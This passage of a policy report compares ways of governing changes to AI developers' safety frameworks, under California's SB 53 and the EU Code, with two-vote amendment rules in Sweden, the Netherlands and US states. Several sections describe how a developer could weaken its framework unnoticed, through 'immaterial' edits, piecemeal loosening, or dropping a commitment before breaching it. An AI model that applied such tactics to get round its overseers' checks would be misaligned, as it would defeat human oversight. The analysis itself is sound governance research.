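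The Illinois figures come from the engrossed version of the bill, which predates enactment. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act itself but not for breaches of the Code alone.

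### What counts as a material modification

None of the three state laws defines a material modification, so the developer is the first to decide whether a change counts as one. SB 53 requires the framework to describe what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a *model* has changed enough to need a new transparency report. It does not require the same explanation for changes to the framework. If the developer decides that an edit is immaterial, it does not have to justify the edit or meet the 30-day deadline, although it must still publish its framework. The attorney general could disagree, but would first have to notice the edit.

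A court might borrow the materiality test from American securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A safety framework has no obvious equivalent to that investor. Anthropic's change to its insider footnote in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, would have mattered a good deal to a security specialist but not to most customers. Anthropic called the change minor but still published it. A less open developer could make the same judgement and publish no explanation. It could also spread a large loosening over several small edits, because SB 53 has no rule for adding them together.

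It may also be unclear which documents the law covers. The statutory definition includes documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever their title. OpenAI might argue that the deadline applies only to its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with the new laws in mind, and not to its older Preparedness Framework, but the definition makes that hard to argue. It might also cover some of the safeguards that Anthropic has moved into its roadmap and risk reports.

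The EU Code largely avoids these arguments because its changelog and filing duties apply to every update, so the developer doesn't decide which edits are trivial. The AI Office will receive some trivial edits as a result.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set criteria for what counts as a material change to a framework, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Under Secretary would also have to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing outside assessors in the same 180 days, so the first criteria might be rough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026.

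### Disclosure afterwards or notice beforehand

California deliberately chose disclosure. Its governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Disclosure after a change lets a developer act quickly, for example by replacing a failing monitoring tool the day it discovers the problem. The 30-day requirement covers stricter rules as well as weaker ones, so simply moving the deadline to before the change would delay both. Advance notice would also produce filings about changes that the developer later rewrites or abandons, whereas a framework published afterwards is already in use. Developers that had to announce changes early might also write vaguer frameworks that seldom need changing.

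Greenblatt argued for advance notice on the grounds that people need time to respond before a change applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that under SB 53 a company can drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The company can even apply the new policy before publishing it. SB 53 may also encourage late amendments. A developer that is about to break one of its own commitments now risks a penalty, but it can avoid the penalty by removing the commitment first. When frameworks were voluntary, either choice would mainly have hurt its reputation.

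The worry that developers will write vague frameworks is serious, but SB 53 already gives them a reason to do so, because they risk a penalty for every precise promise they break. Developers need to act quickly mainly when they tighten their rules, so a legislature could keep the 30-day period for those changes and require developers to publish any weakening before it takes effect.

As of early December 2026, no known bill proposed requiring advance notice of framework changes, although several federal proposals were still being revised. An earlier federal discussion draft closely followed the three states' laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for minimum standards, outside verification and an agency able to update the rules, but not for advance notice.

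## How has the two-vote rule worked in Sweden and the Netherlands?

In Sweden almost nothing fails at the second vote, because the parties settle their differences before the first. Several Dutch amendments have failed at the second reading, but more because of the two-thirds majority required there than because of the election in between. This suggests that double passage gives politicians a reason to bargain early, but there is much less evidence that voters use the wait to make up their minds.

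### The Swedish procedure

Chapter 8 of the Instrument of Government, one of Sweden's four fundamental laws, sets the procedure for changing any of the four. A proposal must reach the chamber of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, at least nine months before an election, unless a large majority of its constitutional committee waives the deadline. The Riksdag then votes, and so far a simple majority of those voting has been enough. An approved proposal is held as *vilande* (resting) until after a general election. The new Riksdag then votes on the same text and must decide before the next ordinary election.

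The two decisions must be identical, so the new Riksdag can adopt or reject the text but cannot change it. This is a strict restart rule, because any new wording has to start the process again and wait for another election. The Riksdag also cannot leave two incompatible proposals pending at once, though it used to do so. *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023), the report of the official all-party inquiry 2020 års grundlagskommitté, explains that earlier reformers objected to this practice because voters could not tell which version parliament preferred.

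The nine months run from the day the proposal reaches the chamber, not from the first vote, so the two votes can be less than nine months apart. The Riksdag first approved an amendment on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on 20 May 2026 and approved it again 175 days later, on 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Another amendment, on dismissing parliamentary ombudsmen, had been pending since the 2022–23 session.

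A minority of the Riksdag can also force a referendum on the proposal if at least 35 of the 349 members ask for one within 15 days of the first vote and at least 117 then vote for it. The referendum takes place on election day. To reject the proposal, the noes must outnumber the yeses and exceed half of the valid votes cast in the parliamentary election. If six million people cast valid votes for parliament, for example, more than three million would have to vote no. The referendum cannot adopt the proposal, so if it isn't rejected, the new Riksdag still has to vote on it. Sweden had never held such a referendum when the inquiry reported in 2023.

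The Riksdag introduced the advance deadline in 1980 and set it at ten months, because governments had often pushed far-reaching proposals through at the end of the last session before an election. It cut the period to nine months in 1989 because ministries complained that the deadline fell in the busiest part of their autumn.

### Why second votes rarely fail in Sweden

Between 1975 and 2023 the Riksdag passed 90 acts creating or changing a fundamental law, according to 2020 års grundlagskommitté. Members held a recorded vote on 46 of them, at one or both stages. The others passed by acclamation at both stages. The committee puts these at 43, but its figures for the separate laws add up to 44. The 90 acts were not 90 separate reforms, because some only tidied the language and a single political agreement could produce several.

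The inquiry, in cautious wording, said it had found no case in which the Riksdag voted down a proposal backed by its constitutional committee, at either the first or the second vote. At least twice, over child pornography and over media law, the Riksdag rejected a proposal that was resting after its first vote and adopted a different one to rest in its place. The inquiry's detailed vote tables cover only proposals that became law, so they can't show how often proposals fail after passing the first vote.

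The political scientist Jan Teorell gives the best explanation of this record, in a chapter of Björkman's *Fundamentala frågor* (2025). He imagines a country where a left bloc and a right bloc alternate in power. The governing bloc can win the first vote alone but may lose its majority in the election before the second, so it has a strong reason to negotiate with the other bloc before proposing anything. Teorell concludes that the intervening election creates an unspoken supermajority requirement, even though each vote formally needs only a simple majority.

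In a hypothetical case where each bloc has an even chance of winning the election and votes only for its own amendments, a government that ignores the opposition has a 50% chance of passing its amendment at the second vote. If it concedes enough to win the opposition's support, its chance is close to 100%. Most governments would give up something for that increase. Most amendments that would fail at the second vote therefore never reach the first, so counting defeats understates the rule's effect.

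The threat of a referendum may also stop proposals before they reach a vote. After the 1982 election, the centre-right parties announced that they would demand a referendum if the government proposed letting some foreign citizens vote in parliamentary elections. The government dropped the plan. This one case is weak evidence, since governments abandon plans for many reasons, but proposals dropped before a vote do not appear in voting records.

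Teorell's argument depends on the government being unsure who will win the next election. A majority that confidently expects re-election can wait out the Swedish rule and then pass exactly what it wanted. A company board whose members expect to keep their seats can do the same.

### Raising the Swedish threshold

The fear that a patient majority could win both votes led to the most recent reform. A committee of inquiry, 2020 års grundlagskommitté, proposed in March 2023 that the second vote should need two thirds of all members of the Riksdag. All the committee's members supported its proposals, including the two members from the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party. Strömmer (2025), the justice minister at the time, presented the government's bill in *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* on 29 April 2025.

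By then the Sweden Democrats had changed their position. In the motion *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165 Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, Rubbestad asked the Riksdag to reject this part of the bill and have the government work out which provisions were central enough to need a two-thirds majority. The objection is reasonable, because the fundamental laws contain plenty of technical detail. An AI safety framework raises the same difficulty, because a rule that protects every sentence equally makes even trivial ones hard to change.

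The Riksdag nevertheless approved the bill for the first time on 1 October 2025. Opponents then asked for a referendum, but their request received 70 votes, 47 fewer than it needed, with 257 members against and 22 absent.

Sweden held its election in September 2026, and on 4 November the new Riksdag adopted the amendment. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) shows 61 Sweden Democrats voting no. The Social Democrats, Moderates, Left, Centre and Christian Democrats cast 243 yes votes. Two thirds of the Riksdag's 349 seats is 233, rounded up, so these five parties could have passed the amendment even under the rule it introduces. The Riksdag adopted several other amendments the same day (Karpmyr, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*, 2026).

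From 1 April 2027, the first vote will need the support of at least half of all members and the second at least two thirds. The first vote must also normally take place at least four months before election day, a deadline the abortion amendment would have missed by about a week. Because the new requirements are part of the Instrument of Government, removing them will also take two thirds, which avoids the weakness Elster found in Poland's law.

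Supporters of the change could say that it mostly confirms existing practice, and one Riksdag document describes two-thirds support as established in Sweden. Whether that is accurate depends on whether absent members are counted. The table gives the inquiry's figures for recorded votes on the three laws that account for nearly all such votes. Two thirds falls between the 65% and 70% columns.

| Law | Recorded votes | At least 65% of those voting | At least 70% of those voting | At least 65% of all members | At least 70% of all members |
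|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument of Government | 44 | 42 | 42 | 39 | 34 |
| Freedom of the Press Act | 27 | 26 | 26 | 22 | 16 |
| Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression | 14 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

Of 27 votes on the press law, only one fell short of two thirds of those voting, but between 5 and 11 fell short of two thirds of all members. Some of these were first votes, which the new threshold does not cover, and parties will presumably get more members to attend when absences count against them. Even so, the new rule is stricter than the old practice.

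Not everyone welcomed the inquiry's proposals. The political science department at Stockholm University observed that the proposals on amendments and on the courts both aimed to take power away from politicians.

### The Dutch procedure

The Dutch constitution has required a larger majority at the second stage for much longer. Under article 137, parliament first passes an ordinary act declaring that it will consider a particular change. This first reading requires a simple majority in each chamber. After the act is published, voters elect a new House of Representatives. Both chambers then hold the second reading, where the change needs two thirds of the votes cast in each.

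Dutch voters elect the 150 members of the House directly, while provincial councillors choose the 75 senators on a separate timetable. So the intervening election renews only one of the two chambers that must approve the amendment. If all senators vote, 26 can block it.

Until 2022 the article referred to "the new" House but did not make clear what should happen if that House never reached a decision, so a proposal could carry over from one parliament to the next. A bill by the Green politician Femke Halsema, which would have let judges test statutes against certain constitutional rights, passed its first reading before the 2010 election. The House declared it lapsed in 2018, after three elections.

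Parliament has since amended article 137 so that the House elected directly after publication of the first-reading act must take the second reading, and the proposal lapses if that House does not decide during its term. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Herijking Grondwetsherzieningsprocedure* (2022) records the House's vote on the change, which itself needed a two-thirds majority. Without this deadline, supporters can hold a proposal back until they have the votes, and voters in the intervening election don't know when the second reading will come. A delay rule for safety frameworks might need an expiry date for the same reason.

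The government also proposed holding the second reading in a joint sitting of both chambers, where 150 of the 225 votes would be enough if everyone took part. It wanted to stop a small minority of senators from blocking a change with broad support in the directly elected Tweede Kamer. The Raad van State, the council that advises on Dutch legislation, recommended dropping the idea. In 2023 members of the Tweede Kamer were still asking about the bill's status.

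### The Dutch failures

The most famous failure came in May 1999, when the Dutch Senate rejected an amendment to introduce a corrective referendum, which would have let citizens vote down acts that parliament had passed. D66, a liberal reform party governing with Labour and the conservative-liberal VVD, had long demanded it. The amendment had passed its first reading, and the House approved it again after the 1998 election. In the Senate it got 49 votes, one short of the 50 needed, with 26 against.

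Hans Wiegel, a former VVD leader, cast the deciding vote against the amendment, the only coalition senator to oppose it. D66 left the government, which resigned but returned some weeks later after the three parties had repaired their agreement. They settled for a temporary law allowing non-binding referendums instead of the constitutional amendment.

The amendment failed because the threshold was higher at the second reading, not because the delay gave a better-informed parliament time to reconsider. The Senate that rejected it had been sitting since 1995 and had approved it at first reading, when a simple majority was enough. The 49 votes out of 75 it received at the second reading would also have been a simple majority.

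The second case concerned mayors. The Dutch government appoints them, and the constitution then required this. An amendment would have removed that requirement and left the method of choosing mayors to ordinary legislation. D66 again led the effort, and its minister for government reform, Thom de Graaf, wanted to follow the amendment quickly with directly elected mayors.

The amendment passed the House at second reading but needed Labour's votes in the Senate. In March 2005 the Labour senators, led by Ed van Thijn, a former mayor of Amsterdam, voted against it, and De Graaf resigned. The senators objected mainly to his plan for elected mayors, and less to removing the rule from the constitution. They blocked the amendment to stop the plan that would have followed it. This was arguably sensible, since they would have lost their leverage once the rule was gone. A later attempt succeeded in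 2018, when elected mayors were no longer likely to follow soon. The failed second reading delayed the change by 13 years.

In early 2021 parliament gave a first reading to another amendment for a binding corrective referendum, this time sponsored by the Socialist Party. After the election that March, the amendment still had majority support in the House, but in 2022 it fell short of the required two thirds and never reached the Senate. The Socialists promptly introduced a new bill, which under the Dutch rules had to go through the whole procedure again, including another election.

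These are the best-known failures of recent decades, not a complete count, and many amendments succeed. The Staatsblad's *Grondwet voor het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2023), the official text of the constitution, lists six amending acts dated 6 July 2022 and a seventh dated 10 February 2023. One bill before the House in April 2022 deleted articles that no longer served a purpose, and the minutes in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Doen vervallen van additionele artikelen die zijn uitgewerkt* (2022) list parties from the far left to the far right in favour.

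The Dutch procedure makes some failures likely, because a proposal can pass its first reading with 51% support and then need 67%. Swedish proposals have so far faced the same threshold at both votes, but from 2027 the second threshold will be higher, as in the Netherlands. This may make little difference if Swedish parties keep agreeing beforehand. Otherwise, Sweden could start to see the kind of defeats it has avoided since 1975.

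### Do voters weigh pending amendments?

Since a decision in 1976, the Swedish parliament has published information about resting amendments before every election. The notice from the Riksdag (2026) listed seven, on subjects ranging from Holocaust denial to accessibility rules for e-books. But a voter who read it still had only one vote for a party, and had to use that vote to express a view on taxes, schools and crime as well.

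An amendment can also combine unrelated questions. The abortion proposal created a constitutional right to abortion, but also allowed the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and to restrict criminal organisations. In the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026), the Left and Green parties object that the power to revoke citizenship goes too far. The new Riksdag could only accept or reject the whole text, so members who shared this objection could not keep the abortion clause and delete the rest. A developer could do the same by attaching a popular new safeguard to an unpopular loosening.

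The choice is even harder when nearly all the parties support an amendment, because a voter who dislikes it has hardly anyone to vote for. The bargaining Teorell describes therefore works against the election's other purpose, which is to let the public decide. His argument holds even if no voter reads a resting proposal, as long as the parties are uncertain who will win.

A Swedish inquiry in 1978, summarised by 2020 års grundlagskommitté, thought that an extra election would probably leave more room than a regular one to examine an amendment awaiting its second vote. But no Swedish government has called an extra election to speed up an amendment. Dutch constitutional lawyers have long complained that issues other than the constitution decide the election between the two votes. The Netherlands last held an early election for an amendment in 1948, when it was preparing for Indonesia's independence.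 Since then, amendments have waited for the next general election.

This argument rests on how the elections work, and surveys of what voters know would be better evidence. But it fits what happened in November 2026. *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* (Johansson, 2026) reported that every amendment before the Riksdag on 11 November passed, including one giving the government more power in peacetime crises. Critics feared a future government might abuse that power, and they had almost a year to make their case. They may have been wrong, or may have persuaded some people, but they did not stop the amendment.

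### Does the formal rule matter at all?

Iceland has much the same formal rule as Sweden, with two identical decisions by simple majority and an election in between. It has amended its constitution seven times since 1944, while Sweden has passed 45 acts amending the Instrument of Government alone since 1975. One possible reason is that Iceland calls the election immediately after the first vote, so its politicians risk their seats whenever they start an amendment, whereas Swedish politicians wait for the next scheduled election. Another is that Swedes are more used to amending their constitution.

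Tom Ginsburg and James Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) argues for the second kind of explanation. They ran a regression on data from many countries and periods, including dictatorships, to see how well features of the amendment procedure predicted how often countries amended their constitutions. These features included the majority required, the number of bodies that had to approve and whether the proposal had to pass in more than one session. They also controlled for the constitution's length, scope and age, among other things.

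They also included what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They had no direct measure of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted amendments better than the formal rules did. Most of the procedural features had no statistically significant effect, and some estimates had the opposite sign from the one expected. In particular, countries that required votes in more than one session amended *more* often.

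The more likely explanation for that last result is that countries expecting frequent amendments choose double passage, perhaps because it seems milder than a referendum. It is hard to believe that making politicians vote twice makes them keener to amend. The measure of amendment culture is also rough. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that it makes American amendment culture look extremely rigid because the United States never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. The Articles lasted less than a decade and are poor evidence of American political culture two centuries later.

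The political scientist George Tsebelis makes a more thorough critique in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*. He doubts that habits formed under an earlier constitution, rather than current problems, determine whether politicians amend the present one. He also found that most of the democracies in his sample kept equally demanding amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so similar amendment rates under the old and new constitutions could reflect the rules just as well as the culture. His sample is much smaller than Ginsburg and Melton's, as he acknowledges, and contains only countries that were democratic in 2013.

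His statistical objection is that past amendment rates can soak up the influence of the rules. He demonstrated this with artificial data in which he knew the right answer. He generated each country's amendment rate *y* from the equation

*y*[*t*] = 1 + 0.1*A* + 0.8*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.4*O* + 0.8*y*[*t* − 1] + *e*

where *A*, *B* and *C* stand for formal rules, *O* for something the researcher fails to measure, such as economic development, and *e* for random error. The term *y*[*t* − 1] is the earlier amendment rate, which Ginsburg and Melton would call culture. The rules and the unmeasured factor also tend to persist over time.

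Tsebelis then ran a regression without *O*, as a researcher would have to. With 100 observations, it estimated the effect of rule *B* at 0.10 and the effect of the earlier rate at 0.98, when the true value of both was 0.8. Someone who saw only those estimates would conclude that culture explained nearly everything and rule *B* hardly mattered.

The simulation shows that Ginsburg and Melton could have got their result even if formal rules mattered, but it does not show that the rules do matter in real countries. The standard error for rule *B* was 0.80, so the estimate of 0.10 is within one standard error of the true value and could easily be due to chance in a single run. The estimate for the earlier rate is more than four standard errors too high, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Tsebelis also gave the earlier rate a large real effect, so amendment culture matters in his example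 too.

Both sides count amendments, whereas Teorell looks at what happens before one. Swedish parties amend their fundamental laws often, but the two-vote rule still gives them a reason to consult their opponents first. If Ginsburg and Melton are right about habits, a developer that revises its framework every month or so will probably still revise it often under a delay rule. Those revisions would matter less if the developer had to win over some of its critics each time.

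## What have US states learned from requiring two legislatures to agree?

Fifteen US states require legislators to approve a constitutional amendment in two sessions, usually with an election in between. In recent years about a third of the amendments that passed the first vote failed at the second, whereas in Sweden almost none do. Amendments are most likely to fail when another party has taken over the legislature. But some failed because legislators changed their minds, and others had to start again because somebody edited the text or forgot to publish it, or because the first vote came too late.

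### Which states vote twice

John Dinan, a political scientist who tracks state constitutions, sorts the fifteen states by the majority they require in the Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States*. Eleven require a simple majority in both sessions, though four of these let the legislature pass an amendment in one session with a larger majority. The remaining four states require more than a simple majority at some stage. The details below come from The Book of the States' *Constitutional Amendment Procedure*, which Dinan compiled with the Council of State Governments.

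| States | Votes in the legislature | Popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, Iowa, Massachusetts, Nevada, New York, Virginia, Wisconsin | Majority twice | After the second vote |
| Connecticut, Hawaii, New Jersey | Majority twice, or a larger majority once | After the legislature approves |
| Pennsylvania | Majority twice, or two thirds once in an emergency | After the legislature approves |
| Tennessee | Majority, then two thirds | After the second vote |
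| Vermont | Two thirds of the senate and a majority of the house, then a majority of both | After the second vote |
| South Carolina | Two thirds, then a majority | Between the two votes |
| Delaware | Two thirds twice | None |

Delaware is the only state where voters never decide directly on an amendment. *The Book of the States* mentions an election between the two legislative votes for Connecticut but not for Hawaii or New Jersey, where the same members may be able to vote both times.

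Most states adopted the rule in the nineteenth century, according to research cited by Kelsey (2026) in *Scott v. McDougle*, an opinion for the Supreme Court of Virginia. Dinan, whom the opinion quotes, explains that the election between the two votes gave people a chance "to unseat legislators who had supported an unpopular amendment". Many states dropped the rule later in the century so they could amend their constitutions faster, while others kept it to encourage deliberation.

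### Do two votes mean fewer amendments?

States whose legislatures must approve a constitutional amendment in two sessions send fewer amendments to voters. Ballotpedia's *States requiring legislative approval of constitutional amendments over two sessions* compares one-session and two-session approval from 2010 to 2018. Legislatures that needed only one session sent voters an average of 1.6 amendments a year, or 1.3 without Alabama and Louisiana, which amend unusually often. Legislatures that needed two sessions sent an average of 0.5. They approved 0.7 a year at the first vote, so the second vote removed only about 0.2.

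Most of the difference, from 1.3 down to 0.7, therefore arose before anyone held a second vote. Perhaps legislators did not propose amendments that they expected the next legislature to reject. Teorell's argument about Sweden predicts this, but nobody can count amendments that were never proposed. The gap could also have other causes, such as shorter constitutions that need less updating, and Ballotpedia's averages do not adjust for them. Ginsburg and Melton, who did adjust for several, found that countries requiring more than one session amended more often.

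Individual states also differ widely from the averages. Dinan (2019), in *Amending Missouri's Constitution*, puts the average for all states at 1.3 amendments a year. South Carolina averages more than four and New York just under two, although both require two legislative votes. Tennessee, Indiana and Vermont, which also require two, amend only once every three or four years, but so do Kentucky and Illinois, which require one.

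A second vote might also filter out amendments that the public dislikes. *Amendments and Length of State Constitutions Updated after 2024 election* (Dinan 2024) gives totals for each state's current constitution. Among the states that require a second vote, Virginia adopted 54 of its 63 proposed amendments, or 86%, and Wisconsin adopted 75%, compared with 65% for all states together. But Vermont, which also requires a second vote, has adopted only 26% since 1793.

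### When another party casts the second vote

The best evidence on second votes comes from Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed in legislatures*, which covers 13 of the states and apparently leaves out Delaware and South Carolina. Between 2010 and 2024, 132 amendments passed a first vote, and 47 (36%) failed in the next session. The failure rate was 81% (17 of 21) when control of the legislature had changed between the two votes, compared with 27% (30 of 111) when it had not.

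Amendments were thus three times as likely to fail after a change of party control, but 30 of the failures, nearly two thirds, happened without one. Ballotpedia does not explain those 30. Some members will have retired or lost their seats even where the same party stayed in control, and legislatures probably ran out of time for some amendments, since the count includes proposals that never reached a vote.

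The 81% figure also rests on a handful of elections. After Republicans lost Pennsylvania's House of Representatives in 2022, none of the six amendments they had approved reached the ballot. In Nevada, Ballotpedia reports, Republicans won control of the legislature in 2014 and held no vote on two Democratic amendments. Democrats won it back in 2016 and stopped four Republican ones. These two states seem to account for 12 of the 17 failures.

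One of the Nevada amendments was a repeal of the state constitution's ban on same-sex marriage. Democrats first approved it in 2013, had to start again in 2017 and got it to voters in 2020, four years later than they could have without the change of control. Virginia's legislature approved a similar repeal in 2021, but Republicans won the House of Delegates that autumn and a subcommittee blocked the amendment on a party-line vote. The legislature later approved it twice more, and in November 2026 it was one of three amendments that each won about 60% of the vote, according to *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional amendments transcended partisanship* (Woods, 2026).

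These amendments could fail without anyone changing their mind, because the election put different people in charge who already had different views. The delay blocked changes that voters turned out to support, which is a drawback of applying the same rule to all amendments regardless of purpose.

### A change of mind in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has a clearer case of legislators reconsidering. Its highest court ruled in 2003 that same-sex couples had a right to marry. In March 2004 legislators approved, by 105 votes to 92, a compromise amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage but created civil unions. The first same-sex couples married that May. The next legislature rejected the same text in September 2005, by 157 votes to 39.

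Support for the amendment had fallen by 66 votes, more than the 2004 election alone could explain. Some legislators had watched couples marry for more than a year and no longer saw a problem. They included Brian Lees, the Republican leader in the state senate, who had helped write the compromise. Others still opposed same-sex marriage and also disliked civil unions, so they preferred a stricter amendment that campaigners were preparing. The delay gave legislators new evidence, but it also let some of them wait for an amendment they liked better.

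The stricter amendment came from a citizens' petition. In Massachusetts such an amendment needs votes from only a quarter of legislators, or 50 out of 200, but in two successive legislatures. It got 62 in January 2007. New governor Deval Patrick, the leaders of both chambers, and groups campaigning for same-sex marriage then lobbied individual members. In June the amendment got 45 votes, five too few.

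Organised opponents could use those five months well because they knew when the second vote would probably come and how many votes they had to win over. Voters played a smaller part than the rule might suggest. The first vote took place on the last day of the old legislature, two months after voters had elected the new one, so they could not take it into account when choosing the legislators who would cast the second vote.

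### Altered text in Indiana

Indiana's legislature approved a marriage amendment in 2011. Its first sentence limited marriage to one man and one woman, and its second denied recognition to any legal status "substantially similar" to marriage for unmarried people, which would have ruled out civil unions. By 2014, when the second vote was due, a coalition that included large employers such as Eli Lilly and Cummins was campaigning against the amendment, and the second sentence was the amendment's weakest point.

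The House deleted that sentence in January 2014, and the Senate approved the shorter version in February. Because both legislatures have to approve the same text, the 2014 approval counted as a first vote. Voters could not decide on the amendment before November 2016, two years later than planned. By the end of 2014, federal courts had overturned Indiana's ban on same-sex marriage, and the legislature did not take up the amendment again.

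Opponents had too few votes to defeat the amendment but enough to edit it, and the restart rule made editing it nearly as useful to them as defeating it. A legislator could vote for the shorter amendment, tell supporters so, and still have helped to delay it. The rule exists to stop people from slipping in a harsher text after the first vote, but here a concession triggered it. Supporters had to either keep the text their critics disliked most or wait another two years. Any restart clause in an AI safety framework could create the same choice.

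### Missed notices in Pennsylvania and Iowa

Some amendments have had to restart the approval process without any legislator opposing them. Pennsylvania's constitution requires the state to advertise an amendment in newspapers in every county at least three months before the election after the first vote. In 2019 the legislature approved an amendment giving people sexually abused as children two years to bring civil suits, even if the normal time limit had passed. The Department of State, which handles the advertisements, forgot to place them in 2020.

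The mistake came to light in February 2021, when the legislature was close to its second approval and supporters expected a popular vote that May. Kathy Boockvar, the head of the department, resigned. Legislators had to start over and approved the amendment a first time, but by the next session Democrats controlled one chamber and Republicans the other. The amendment had supporters in both parties, but according to Ballotpedia, Republicans wanted to pass it in a single resolution with several others, while Democrats wanted it on its own. The session ended in November 2024 without a second approval. By then, survivors had waited at least three and a half years longer because of the missed advertisement.

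Iowa made the same mistake in 2018, when the secretary of state's office failed to publish two amendments in time. The legislature had approved both, one on gun rights and the other on who succeeds a governor, and both had to restart the approval process. Voters approved the gun amendment in November 2022, two years after they could first have voted on it.

These penalties seem disproportionate, since few Pennsylvanians learn about amendments from legal notices in newspapers and the press had covered this one widely. But if the rule excused harmless mistakes, somebody would have to decide which mistakes were harmless, and officials could omit a notice and then argue that everyone knew anyway. The more serious objection is that the penalty fell on survivors, who had no control over the department. If an AI developer failed to publish a loosening it had proposed, the penalty would fall on the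 developer that made the mistake.

### Virginia and the election already under way

In autumn 2025 Virginia's Democrats wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts before the 2026 elections, in response to states that had redrawn theirs early. A bipartisan commission normally redraws the districts once a decade, so the Democrats needed a constitutional amendment. The existing districts split 6–5 between the parties, and the Democrats' map would probably have split 10–1 in their favour. WHRO (2026), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported that legislators introduced the amendment on 27 October.

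| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Early voting begins for the House of Delegates |
| 31 October 2025 | The legislature approves the amendment for the first time |
| 4 November 2025 | Election Day |
| January 2026 | The new legislature approves the amendment again |
| 21 April 2026 | Voters approve it, with 51.7% in favour |
| 8 May 2026 | The Supreme Court of Virginia declares the result void |

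Under Virginia's constitution, the legislature holds the second vote in the first regular session after "the next general election" of the House of Delegates. More than 1.3 million people, about 40% of the eventual total, had already voted by 31 October. The state argued that the election took place only on 4 November, between the two legislative votes. Republican challengers replied that the election had begun on 19 September, so the legislature had held its first vote during it.

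The court agreed with the challengers by four votes to three. Kelsey, who wrote for the majority, held that a general election includes the whole period in which people cast ballots and officials receive them. Dictionaries going back to 1735 supported this reading, as did the history of colonial Virginia, where voting could last for days. Kelsey's better argument was that the election is meant to let people choose candidates according to their position on the amendment, and 1.3 million people had voted before the legislature approved it. If only Election Day counted, legislators could have held the first vote on 3 November. Virginia had put 63 amendments to voters since 1971, and the state could not name one that the legislature had first approved after voting began.

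Chief Justice Powell, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, relied on how Virginia's laws use the word "election". By statute, a general election takes place "on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November", and early voting starts 45 days "prior to" an election, so early voting can hardly be part of the election. Legislators had adopted almost the same definition in 1970, while debating the current constitution. Powell also warned that a 45-day election would have odd results, because the constitution says that nobody can be made to attend court as a juror or witness during an election in which they can vote. A primary and a general election would then disrupt trials for about 90 days a year. The majority answered that a word can have different meanings in different clauses, and that a modern statute cannot redefine a constitutional term dating from 1870.

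Powell's reading fits the statutes better, but it would let legislators comply with the rule while defeating its purpose for two voters in five. The majority's reading is better on that point, though it sets no minimum period either. Under it, a first vote on 18 September would apparently have been valid, leaving the earliest voters one day to find out about it. Sweden's nine-month minimum prevents this problem.

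From 1870, Virginia's constitution required the state to publish an amendment at least three months before the election, but legislators removed the requirement when they drafted the 1971 constitution. A statute still required court clerks to post the text at courthouse doors three months ahead. For the 2025 election, the deadline was early August, nearly three months before anyone introduced the redistricting amendment. The trial judge, Jack Hurley, treated the missing notices as a separate violation. The Supreme Court found the amendment invalid on other grounds and left that question open.

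The ruling also came very late. According to Levitt, in *McDougle v. Nardo (also Scott v. McDougle)*, Hurley voided the legislature's action in January, but in February the state Supreme Court let the referendum go ahead while the state appealed. The state had cited a 1912 precedent to argue that judges could not intervene until people had voted. As a result, 3.1 million people voted on an amendment whose fatal defect dated from the previous October. The docket for *No. 25A1240* (2026) shows that on 15 May the U.S. Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling. A dispute over the length of a delay is much less disruptive if it is settled before the change takes effect.

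The second legislative vote made no difference in Virginia. Democrats kept control of the House of Delegates, and the amendment passed on party lines both times. The rule had an effect only because opponents could sue and a court was willing to enforce it, and it may only have delayed the change. Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won’t Rule Out New Maps* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that key lawmakers might try again. To use the same process, they would need to pass an amendment before the November 2027 election and again in 2028.

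The question the court left open is now before Hurley again. Virginia's new reproductive rights amendment won about 62% of the vote in November 2026. Legislators had first approved it early in 2025, long before voting began, so its opponents cannot reuse the argument about the interval. Instead they claim that the ballot wording was misleading and that officials never posted the text at courthouses before the 2025 election. The state replies that legislators have since repealed the posting duty and that the repeal covers earlier cases. *Virginia Reproductive Rights Amendment Clears Court Hurdle* (Henderson, 2026) reports that on 4 December Hurley declined to block certification but let the suit continue. Hurley plans to rule before the amendment takes effect on 1 January.

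## What in a company could do the work of the intervening election?

Nothing in an AI company fully replaces the election that some constitutions require between two votes on an amendment. An independent trust or foundation comes closest, because its members can refuse a change without losing money. But they choose their own successors, and Anthropic's trust has no veto over changes to the safety framework.

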